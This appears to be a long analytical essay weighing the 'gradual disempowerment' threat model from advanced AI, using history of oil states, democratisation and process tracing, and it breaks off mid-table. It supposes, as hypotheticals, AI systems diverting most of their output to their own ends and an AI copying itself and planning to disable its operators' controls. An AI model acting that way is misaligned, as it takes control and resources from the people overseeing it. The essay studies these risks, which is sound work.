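Critics often answer the worry about one system by pointing to another. Kulveit calls this a shell game, after the trick in which the ball is never under the shell you lift. They say that if people lose their wages, the state can redistribute. If the state no longer needs its citizens, democratic values will restrain it. If those values erode, people can pay for better media, or the government can regulate it.

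The term comes from TsviBT's *Shell games* (2022), which compares some plans for making AI safe to designs for perpetual-motion machines. The inventor of one such machine might say that the weights on one side of a wheel rise because the other side pulls them up, and that the other side pulls harder because its weights have slid outwards. When someone asks what pushes those weights back in, the inventor points to a ramp at the bottom. Each answer sounds reasonable, but nothing in the machine supplies the energy to keep it moving.

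The charge has some force against Davidson. He relies on people's wealth to protect their culture, and on property law and taxation to protect their wealth, so much of his argument depends on the state. But his main argument about the state is that its leaders would keep their power, which would do little to protect everyone else.

But critics can reasonably rely on several systems. TsviBT notes that different beams may support a building depending on where people put heavy objects inside it. If AI weakened the economy in one decade and the state in another, each could keep working while people repaired the other. Kulveit's objection works only if the same pressure reaches all the systems at about the same time. Conservation of energy lets physicists reject every perpetual-motion machine without inspecting it, but no comparable law shows that people must lose influence once nobody needs their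 work. Parents look after children who earn nothing, and voters in many countries support generous pensions. The shell-game charge gives good reason to ask critics which system would ultimately preserve people's influence, but it doesn't show that none would.

### One root cause and three channels

The single root cause of disempowerment in this argument is AI that can do things better or more cheaply than people can. It acts through the economy, culture and the state, and damage to each worsens the damage to the others. Whether to speak of one cause or several depends on where someone hopes to intervene. Keeping AI from replacing people would protect all three systems at once, but if replacement were allowed, each system would need its own defence.

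Kulveit and colleagues discuss how each system could go wrong independently, which might suggest that the channels are redundant and any one would be enough. Their conclusion, however, stresses that the systems could fail together. It helps to imagine that only one channel operates:

- If people lost only their wages, they could still vote for a share of the AI companies' profits.
- If only the state stopped needing people, it could become very oppressive. But as long as the economy needed workers, rulers would have a reason to keep them alive and reasonably skilled.
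- If only culture changed, people would still have their money and votes. They might use them to hand their decisions to machines, and the other two systems would then fail as a result.

On this reasoning, the channels are closer to joint causes of a permanent loss, because a single healthy system would leave people some means of repairing the others. Suppose the three channels fail independently, each with a 50 per cent chance. The chance of disempowerment is then 12.5 per cent if all three have to fail, and 87.5 per cent if one failure is enough. But the channels are not really independent, since the same AI would put pressure on all three. If they always failed together, the chance would be 50 per cent in both cases.

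The argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that the systems depend on each other, since people could otherwise lose badly in one system and recover through another. Interdependence could let a failure in one system spread until no means of recovery remained, provided that each system passed on enough of its damage to keep the process going.

### Whether people could respond in time

Davidson thinks people could deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerged. They would have years to study it, a growing incentive to stop it, and powerful AI to help them. He also argues that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that leaders who deal with each other repeatedly can often learn to cooperate. He considers research on AI takeovers and coups urgent because it might be too late to resist them by the time they became obvious.

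One of the paper's authors answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power followed by AI systems taking over. Anyone who did so would gain an advantage now, so rivals would have to accept similar deals to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do it.

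In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo gives a different reason to doubt that people could wait. "Policy myopia" means attending to visible crises while neglecting slower and larger dangers. Suppose a health ministry keeps moving its experts from prevention to whichever emergency AI-driven media bring to people's attention. The prevention specialists leave, and the ministry relies more on AI for long-term planning. Soon nobody on the staff can tell whether the AI's plans are good. By then the AI's goals may also be out of date, because they reflect the values people held when they built it.

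Sahoo expresses this in an equation for C, the capacity of people in an institution to challenge and change what AI recommends:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions an institution delegates to AI, and δ is the yearly loss of capacity that full delegation causes, which Sahoo sets at 8 per cent. The 9 per cent loss from disuse, α, applies only in years when people don't use their capacity. An institution that delegated everything and stopped using its staff's judgement would lose 17 per cent of its capacity a year, or slightly more than half in four years. An institution that delegated only some decisions would delegate more as its capacity fell, which would make capacity fall further.

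With these figures, recovery becomes infeasible after about 18 years. Formal rights to challenge AI decisions only postpone that point to about 25 years, and protected budgets for prevention postpone it to about 38. Sahoo also warns that rights of appeal can do harm if they make decisions look accountable when hardly any appeal succeeds. The paper's remedies are deliberately inefficient, and include decisions that humans must debate themselves and barriers that stop companies from turning wealth into political influence.

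The mechanism is plausible, but the model gives it little support. In the equation, an institution's capacity can hold steady or fall but never grow, so any lasting delegation eventually reduces it to almost nothing. Sahoo reports that a point of no return appeared at both low and high rates of loss, after anything from 8 to 50 years. That result follows from the form of the equation, whatever real institutions are like. The paper's one historical test, on American federal spending, wrongly treats $150 billion as about 86 per cent of the 2007 federal budget, when the government spent well over $2 trillion that year.

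Davidson's most general objection is his guess that other AI catastrophes are about ten times as likely as gradual disempowerment. Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit counts an AI system as aligned if it roughly "does what the developer wants and approves". He accepts that gradual disempowerment would need misalignment if "aligned" meant carrying out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole. But Davidson said he would worry much more about power-seeking AI even under Kulveit's looser definition.

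Another author replied that a danger can deserve attention even if it is less likely than the worst alternatives. If the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI were 10 per cent, a danger one tenth as likely would still mean a 1 per cent chance of losing control permanently. Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, and owners who had to use somewhat misaligned systems to keep up with competitors, even though the systems diverted more than 99 per cent of their output to their own purposes. In this scenario, people adopted ideologies that excused the diversion and ignored the few who objected. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought such large changes unlikely.

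### Resistance and differences between countries

Jedlička disputes the assumption that AI will replace people without much opposition. He argues that the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only positive feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and leave out negative feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. For example, job losses might lead to strikes, new parties and laws that slow automation.

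Jedlička thinks such a reaction could come before the harm, because people act on what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, which makes it fail. A prediction can also lead people to prevent what was predicted, as when those who expect AI to take their jobs organise to stop it. Jedlička calls the most extreme version a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of extremely powerful AI. This break could happen before the technology arrives, and could change the technology or prevent it.

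Opposition to AI has already begun to appear. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, activists have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than textile workers were two centuries ago. But AI would also create defenders. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on the industry, and a resistance movement of people displaced by AI.

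Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party controls how companies use technology, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. These differences could lead to different outcomes, and a country that kept people in important roles could be an example to others.

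Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI and norms against excessive autonomy, so the charge that they consider only positive feedback is too strong. They expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. They also consider countries that refuse to adopt AI, and warn that the most powerful economies might then be those whose people had the least influence. Differences between countries would protect people only if the cautious countries could remain secure and reasonably prosperous. Jedlička is right, however, that the paper doesn't explain when resistance succeeds. It describes how an automated police force could prevent a revolt, but people would have many years to object before any government had one.

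Jedlička's criticism makes the conclusion less certain but doesn't offer a different forecast. He doesn't claim that resistance would win. A failed revolt could strengthen the system it attacked, and some paths could still end in disempowerment. Society might also follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest broke out with little warning.

### The resistance of 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed. According to Fortune (2026), it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement did not ask for a stop or a pause, and that the signatories wanted governments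 involved because they believed no company or country could slow down alone.

The statement supports both sides. The people building AI were hardly the passive public that Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios assume, and they organised before the harm they feared had happened. But their reasoning was very similar to that of Kulveit and colleagues. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses.

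Governments can also overrule the companies, at least for now, even when a great deal of money is at stake. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own.

The most direct test of whether a company can slow down came from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, he wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that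 no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The gain is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues.

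Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little in the meantime, because they could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

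These estimates depend on an uncertain model, but the difference between six weeks and three days fits the argument about competition well, because Anthropic gave up something valuable and the world gained very little time. Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an international agreement.

The events of 2026 show that people will not simply watch. But they fall short of Jedlička's "social singularity", which he defines as a response strong enough to redirect AI development, beyond protest or regulatory delay. They are also less informative about gradual disempowerment than about sudden loss of control, because the statement and Anthropic's delay both concern the most advanced future models. Neither would stop an employer from replacing staff with the AI that companies already sell.

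## How far the history of states supports the argument

The historical argument for gradual disempowerment is that states served people when they depended on those people, so they will stop once AI removes that dependence.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as stated. A shopkeeper may be polite to the customers he needs and equally polite to everyone else, out of habit or because politeness takes no effort. The argument needs a stronger first premise, that little else would have made states serve people if states hadn't depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues believe something close to this, but history offers few cases to test it against, because nearly every state has needed people.

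Dependence was also never enough by itself to win people rights. Caribbean sugar planters needed their slaves and Russian landowners needed their serfs, but they forced them to work. People seem to have gained rights mainly where rulers needed something that the people could withhold or that was hard to get by force. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in schools and the rule of law and gave way to democracy after two generations. In his interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud similarly argued that schooling and political rights spread in the West because the countries that offered them grew richer and fought better than their rivals.

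In these examples, rights grew as states came to need people more. The inference about AI is that rights would shrink as states came to need people less, so the most useful cases are governments that could fund themselves without relying on their people.

### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state depends on rent, which here means income from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield or a canal. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) uses the standard definition, from Hazem Beblawi, in which foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it. Everyone else only distributes or spends it.

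Such income could weaken democracy in several ways. A government with oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, which makes them less likely to demand a say in how it spends. It can buy support with jobs and favours. It can also keep businesses, unions and charities dependent on its money, so that no independent group grows strong enough to oppose it. Ross calls these three together the rentier effect, and adds that oil can pay for more soldiers and police.

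All of this could apply to a government that depended on taxes from a few AI companies, which is why Drago and Laine modelled their "intelligence curse" on the oil states. AI companies might sell mostly to customers at home, so the income would not fit Beblawi's definition exactly, but the mechanism requires only that a government collect its money without most people's help.

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and asked whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted a lower score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil exports worth about 45 per cent of the economy, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, lowered the score by 1.5 points.

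The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. If its average income was $800 before the discovery, the country would lose 0.93 points within five years, even after allowing for the new wealth. At $8,000, it would lose only 0.16. Large discoveries in Norway, Britain and the United States had no discernible effect.

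Exports of minerals such as copper were also associated with less democracy, but food exports were associated with slightly more. This fits the inference about dependence well, because farming employs many people and pays most of its income to them, while a mine or an oilfield employs few and pays the state.

The evidence for the tax mechanism in particular is weaker. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic the following year. But adding taxes to the calculation reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxation there had led to revolts but not demands for democracy.

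### Comparing countries with themselves

Oil states may be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors struck oil there in 1938. Comparing each country only with itself at other times removes the influence of anything about the country that doesn't change. Ross mentions in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

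Haber and Menaldo (2011) based *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on this objection, using data going back to 1800. They examined whether each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals became less democratic as its resource income grew. Only eight did, while 19 showed the opposite pattern and 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests on a larger group of countries found no harmful effect either.

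Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They pointed out that no country produced oil before 1860, and that only four produced much as late as 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Rentier state theory concerns governments that collect the rent, so data from most of the two centuries could not test it.

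They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had no control group for the 53 countries. A farmer who spreads fertiliser in a good summer will see his crops grow, but he can't credit the fertiliser unless they grow more than his neighbour's. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, while countries without oil changed much more:

| Yearly chance of a transition to democracy | Without oil | With oil |
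|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country without oil would have had about a 56 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within those 22 years, compared with about 29 per cent for a country with oil. Andersen and Ross also repeated Haber and Menaldo's comparison of each country with itself over time, but allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after about 1980. They found that oil held democracy back in the later period.

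Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, because they tested the theory in the period it applies to. Their result is still less secure than the table suggests. They admit they can't prove the nationalisations caused the change. The estimated effect of a large rise in oil income is about 1 point on a 100-point scale if the break is placed in 1980, and nearly 5 points if it is placed in 1984. They also calculate that oil explains only about 3 per cent of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries, so even if the effect is real, other factors mattered far more.

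The most important finding for AI comes from Andersen and Ross, who report that oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. Ross's (2013) review of later research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, likewise finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This supports the claim that rulers who don't need their people's money find it easier to refuse them power. But Kulveit and colleagues also need the claim that governments which already answer to their people will stop doing so, and the oil evidence gives that claim much less support.

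Some countries are exceptions to the average. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource income helped make them rich, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. But Venezuela later lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, two presidents who controlled the oil money.

### Norway, Botswana and the Gulf

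Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. It adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave all adults the vote in 1913, long before companies found oil there in 1969. Voters, courts and newspapers could therefore watch what the government did with the money. The state saves most of it in a fund and still taxes Norwegians heavily.

Botswana relied far more on its resources than Norway did. In Ross's figures for 1995, minerals, mostly diamonds, came to 35 per cent of Botswana's economy, the highest share of any country he lists, while fuel exports came to 13 per cent of Norway's. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and when the party that had always governed lost in 2024, it gave up power peacefully.

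Institutions that existed before the resource income explain Norway's success better than Botswana's. Geologists found Botswana's first large diamond deposit in 1967, when the country's constitution was about a year old. Botswana did have an older tradition of public assemblies, where chiefs heard criticism before making decisions. But many other African countries had elected parliaments at independence and soon lost them, so starting with good institutions can't be the whole explanation. The key question for research on resources, according to van der Ploeg (2011) in *Natural Resources Curse or Blessing*, is why countries such as Norway and Botswana succeeded while others with similar wealth did badly.

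Both governments also still needed their people. Norway's needed workers outside the oil industry, and soldiers during the Cold War. Botswana's needed teachers, clerks and police officers. The two countries are good evidence that democracy can survive when a government gets a large part of its income without its citizens' help, but they cannot show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

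The small Gulf monarchies come closer to that, but they fit the inference badly. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. For decades, many could not change jobs without their employer's permission. The state could more easily do without its citizens' labour, yet they get free healthcare, subsidised housing and well-paid public jobs. The people the state needs most have the fewest rights, partly because employers can send them home and hire others.

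Citizens of these monarchies have comfort and little power, much like people in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their rulers are generous partly because a few hundred thousand discontented citizens, some of whom serve in the army, could still threaten the ruling family. A government with automated police would have less to fear from its citizens.

Oil and gas also left rulers in charge. The emir of Qatar gained power from gas revenue, while most of his subjects had little say in how he used it. This fits Tom Davidson's objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that states which no longer need their citizens would concentrate power in a few people's hands rather than take it from everybody. To show that everybody would lose power, Kulveit and colleagues have to rely on other parts of their argument.

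### Taxes, soldiers and the fear of revolt

Kulveit and colleagues take their account of why states became more responsive from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. To pay for constant wars, European rulers needed money from people who could hide it or move it abroad, so they bargained with those people, often through parliaments. Later, states needed mass armies, whose soldiers fought better if they had some reason to, and workers educated enough to supply those armies. Rulers provided schools, pensions and the vote partly in return for this cooperation.

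Tilly knew that rulers did not always have to bargain. Where there was little trade and landlords were strong, rulers could take what they wanted by force. Russia, for example, conscripted serfs for 25 years and gave them no political rights in return. His theory therefore predicts that people will gain most when they control something that rulers can't easily seize.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested the claim about soldiers directly in *Martial Origins of Democracy*, comparing the history of conscription with the history of democracy across many countries. Conscription made a government more likely to extend the vote, but only during wars, when the conscripts were under arms. They found no link between conscription and any other part of democratisation. Military service may have helped people win the vote, but this is far from showing that it kept governments responsive in peacetime.

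Many scholars think fear mattered more than bargaining. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. A ruler could promise cheaper bread to an angry crowd and break the promise once the crowd went home. The vote was harder to take back, so people had more reason to trust it. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) examined extensions of the vote around the world and concluded that poorer men won it by threatening revolution. Women, however, seem to have gained it mainly because parties expected to benefit from their votes.

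The threat of revolution is hard to measure, and unrest and reform may both result from something else, as Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* acknowledges. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore looked at revolutions in neighbouring countries, which could frighten a government without being caused by its own policies. In 1848, for example, the Danish king agreed to give up absolute rule a month after revolutionaries overthrew the king of France. Across Europe between 1820 and 1938, Aidt and Jensen found robust evidence that such threats led governments to extend the vote, and some evidence that wars did too. The method can't fully rule out a common cause, because bad harvests and trade slumps could unsettle several countries at once.

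Oil revenue can change how a ruler responds to the fear of revolt. After uprisings overthrew the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, the king of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and jobs, but did not offer an elected parliament. Most nineteenth-century kings could not have afforded to do this, but a government with large AI revenues could.

Tilly's account and the account based on revolt both suggest that AI would weaken people's position, but they imply different safeguards. If people gained influence because states needed their taxes, keeping governments dependent on broad taxation would help, perhaps by giving citizens shares in AI companies and taxing the dividends. It would be more important to keep human soldiers and police, who could refuse to fire on a crowd, if people gained influence because rulers feared revolt.

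Duvenaud expects AI to increase the number of protesters as well as the means of stopping them. He told Wiblin that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work and plenty of free time, a state that let them protest as freely as people can now would collapse. Governments would then restrict protest, and they could also restrict movement because people would no longer need to travel to work. This is speculative, since many countries already have large numbers of pensioners, who rarely hold disruptive protests. But it explains why a government might become harsher towards people it no longer needed instead of ignoring them.

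Women's suffrage offers some hope, because women gained the vote without threatening a revolution. Parties that compete for votes have a reason to serve anyone who can vote, employed or not, but only as long as elections decide who governs.

### How kings lost their power

A commenter on Davidson's post objected to Jan Kulveit's example of the British king because British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied it and lost his throne to a king who accepted tighter limits. In France, revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. In this account, later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. The equivalent for AI would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to a takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

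The British record partly supports both of them. Two revolutions in the seventeenth century ended the kings' claim to rule without Parliament. Much of the later loss of royal power was slow and undramatic. No monarch has vetoed a law since 1708. In 1760 George III handed Parliament the income from the crown's lands in return for a fixed yearly payment. William IV was the last king to dismiss a government, in 1834. Fear of revolution may explain some of these steps, but the veto had fallen out of use long before the French Revolution.

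The violent episodes also fit Tilly's theory. Charles I had governed without Parliament for eleven years, but he recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. Louis XVI convened the Estates-General in 1789 because his treasury was nearly empty. Either king might have kept his crown if he had had a large income that didn't depend on taxing his subjects, such as revenue from oil.

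Commenters suggested two other explanations. One was persuasion. The best writers were mostly commoners, and some of the kings and nobles who read them came to believe that they ought to share power. The other was that kings had lost their function. In the Middle Ages, lords accepted kings because kings settled disputes that would otherwise have led to fighting. Once kings had enough power to actually rule, this justification no longer applied.

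These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If kings mostly yielded to force, people are likely to lose power in an open crisis, and other countries would have at least one terrible example to learn from. If kings yielded to persuasion, opinion would change before the law did. Surveys would show growing support for the view that machines deserved to govern, and the change might be hard to call a loss because people would have agreed to it. If kings lost power because nobody needed them, people could lose power without a crisis or a change of opinion, as officials consulted them less often.

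The comparison is confusing because people today could be in the position of either the king or the crowd. Humanity is like the king in having formal authority that it might lose to more capable subordinates, but ordinary people are also like the crowd, whose influence comes from being able to frighten those in charge. The king's history suggests that people should keep real control over money and force, while the crowd's suggests that they should keep the ability to resist whoever controls money and force. A government's automated army might protect humanity's authority, provided that the army stayed obedient, but it might also leave most people unable to resist the government.

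### How AI would differ from past states

Every earlier government needed some people, even governments funded by oil. The Shah of Iran spent much of his oil money on his armed forces, but strikes by oil workers cut off his exports in late 1978, and his generals declared the army neutral in February 1979. If machines had run the oilfields and the army, neither group could have brought him down. This history is alarming because the limit on how badly a ruler could behave depended on people whom AI might replace. However, the record covers only governments that needed people to varying degrees, so any conclusion about one that needed nobody has to extend the trend beyond every known case.

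Subjects could often flee, and rulers who lost them also lost taxes and soldiers. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, largely to stop the loss of workers. A state that didn't need workers would have less reason to build a wall, but it would also have less reason to treat people well so that they stayed. Other countries might not want the refugees either, if machines did the work there too. This difference from past states also makes the history more alarming.

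Neighbours or successors replaced states that failed their people badly enough. Competition between states was often brutal, but in the long run it tended to reward governments whose people worked and served willingly. With AI, competition might reward governments that spent the least on people. Duvenaud worries that democracies that respected their citizens' rights would be at a disadvantage against governments that restricted those rights. If he is right, competition would spread bad government instead of correcting it as it used to, and the past is a poor guide to how people would recover.

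AI could also affect every country within a few decades. Rome's fall, by contrast, left Persia and China standing, and Norway could learn from the mistakes of earlier oil producers. A worldwide loss of influence would leave no unaffected country to help the others or serve as a model, which is a reason to worry that the loss could become permanent. History can't show how likely such a loss is, because there has been no earlier worldwide change of this kind. Countries may still adopt AI at different speeds, which would give the slower ones some time to learn from the rest.

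The most reassuring difference between past states and a future with advanced AI is wealth. For most of history, a ruler who fed the poor had less to spend on his army. If AI made the economy twenty times larger, a government could give everyone today's average income with 5 per cent of the country's output. Oil-rich governments have often shared money when they could easily afford to, even with people whose work they hardly needed. Wealth is less reassuring if land or energy eventually becomes scarce, as Duvenaud expects.

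## Evidence that could tell the accounts apart

Every earlier state needed people, so historical evidence can't show which account of AI is right. That will take evidence about AI itself, which will come from a single case because nobody can compare worlds that adopted AI with worlds that didn't. Historians of Rome have the same difficulty, as do political scientists who study a single war or revolution.

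Political scientists use process tracing for such cases. A researcher works out what each rival explanation of an event implies about the steps that led to it, then looks for traces of those steps. Collier (2011) teaches the method in *Understanding Process Tracing* with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow to the head. The police suspect Fitzroy Simpson, a stranger who had been looking for inside information at the stables.

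A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. If Simpson had taken the horse, the stable dog would almost certainly have barked, because he was a stranger to it. The dog stayed quiet, which is strong evidence that Simpson didn't take the horse. It would have stayed quiet for anyone it knew, so passing this test doesn't prove that a suspect is guilty.

Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing one weakens it only slightly. Straker was carrying a small surgical knife that could lame a horse without leaving an obvious wound, which is strong evidence that he took the horse out himself to injure it. Not finding a knife would have been only weak evidence of his innocence, because he might still have been guilty without it.

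Collier's list has two other tests. A "straw in the wind" makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. A "doubly decisive" test, which historians rarely have the evidence for, confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals, as a film of the crime might.

The plague of 541 fails a hoop test as an explanation of Odoacer's coup because it came 65 years after the coup. The arrowheads that archaeologists found scattered through the burned ruins of Ugarit are close to a smoking gun for an attack on the city. But they don't show why the city was too weak to resist, so we can't tell from them whether raiders were the only cause of its fall or one of several.

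These tests depend on facts that may be doubtful. If Holmes had suspected that someone had drugged the dog, its silence would have been much weaker evidence. The political scientist James Mahoney points out that such doubt turns a hoop test or a smoking-gun test into a straw-in-the-wind test.

The same tests apply to AI. If people in some country lost their political influence while employers still competed for their labour, an account that traced every loss of influence to lost jobs would fail a hoop test. Records of an AI system secretly copying itself and planning to disable its operators' controls would be close to a smoking gun for an attempted takeover. But finding no such records wouldn't show that every system was harmless.

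### Likelihood ratios

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, argue that researchers don't need the names of the tests, because evidence differs in strength and not in kind. What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one account than under another. To estimate it, a researcher imagines that one account is true and asks how surprising the observation would be, then does the same for the rival. Bayes' rule gives the result:

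new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Even a dramatic observation does not change the odds between the two accounts if it is equally probable under both, because the likelihood ratio is then 1.

Fairfield and Charman suggest measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the evidence's likelihood under one hypothesis and its likelihood under another. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. They would call evidence decisive at roughly 30 decibels. They criticise an earlier example of a "smoking gun" in which the evidence was 20 per cent likely if a hypothesis was true and 5 per cent likely if it was false, a ratio of 4, or only 6 decibels.

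They also say that each hypothesis needs a definite rival. Suppose police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is weak evidence against him if the only other suspect is his bitter former wife, who could have planted it, but much stronger evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger. "Gradual disempowerment won't happen" is too vague to serve as a rival. It could be true because machines take over suddenly first, because a few people keep all the power, or because people in general keep their influence, and we would expect different evidence in each case.

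Rival accounts may also overlap, as Collier accepts in a note added to his article in 2019. A takeover that succeeds only because people had already lost much of their influence fits both sides of the AI debate. Fairfield and Charman would define such mixtures as separate hypotheses. To explain why a president broke campaign promises, they would distinguish five hypotheses, from "predominantly" serving voters' interests to "predominantly" seeking personal gain, with three mixtures in between. They admit that it is hard to say exactly where one ends and the next begins.

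### A worked example

This section compares two accounts of a slow loss of control. In the one-root account, people lose their influence because institutions no longer need their labour, and everything else follows from that. In the several-routes account, lost jobs, an automated state and a culture made by machines could each disempower people without the others. We assume even odds between the two accounts at the start. All the probabilities below are invented to show the method.

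Suppose first that labour's share falls, meaning that less of a country's income goes to wages. AI replaces workers under both accounts, so this might be 80 per cent likely under either. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds between the accounts remain even.

A falling labour share could still count against a third account, in which people keep their influence. Suppose that a falling share is only 30 per cent likely if this account is true, and that each account starts with a probability of one third. Observing a falling share would then raise the one-root and several-routes accounts to 42 per cent each and lower the third to 16 per cent. This would help a good deal in deciding whether to worry at all, but not in deciding which kind of loss to worry about.

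If people's political influence eroded even where their jobs were protected, this would be surprising under the one-root account, but still perhaps 20 per cent likely, since influence can fade for reasons unrelated to AI. Under the several-routes account it might be 60 per cent likely. That is three times as likely, so even odds would become 3 to 1 in favour of several routes, a probability of 75 per cent.

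If people instead kept their influence where jobs were protected, the odds would move to 2 to 1 in favour of the one-root account, because that result would be 80 per cent likely under the one-root account and 40 per cent likely under the several-routes account.

A ratio of 3 is slightly less than 5 decibels, which is noticeable but far from decisive. Someone who began at 6 to 1 in favour of one root would still favour it by 2 to 1. If seven countries each supplied independent evidence of this strength, the combined ratio would be 3⁷, or 2,187, which passes the 30-decibel mark.

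Evidence from different countries is rarely independent, though. If influence eroded in the first country because trust in government was falling worldwide, we would expect it to erode in the second country too, whichever account was true. The probability of that erosion might be 60 per cent under the one-root account and 75 per cent under the several-routes account. The second country would then multiply the odds by only 1.25, bringing them to 3.75 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

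The test also works only if "protected" means that people's labour still matters, for example because a country has kept AI out of most workplaces but not out of its ministries or news media. A law that forced companies to keep idle staff on the payroll would protect wages, but employers still wouldn't need those people's work, so the one-root account could easily explain a loss of their influence.

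The figures of 20 and 60 per cent are guesses, and Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers are always partly arbitrary in this kind of research. They see the main benefit as showing people exactly where they disagree. A critic who thinks elected governments often stop listening to voters without AI might raise the 20 per cent to 40. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the critic and the original researcher could check how often this happened in the decades before AI.

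### What to expect under each account

The accounts differ most clearly in four respects. The entries below are inferences from the threat models, and the people who proposed those models might revise these inferences.

| | Sudden takeover by AI | Slow loss from one cause (labour no longer needed) | Reinforcing erosion of economy, state and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | People keep most of their influence until an abrupt loss | Jobs and wages go first, then political influence | Loss may start in any system and then speeds up in the others |
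| Differences between countries | Small, since one system could act everywhere at once | Influence falls furthest where AI has replaced most workers | Countries with equal job losses diverge, depending on their media and governments |
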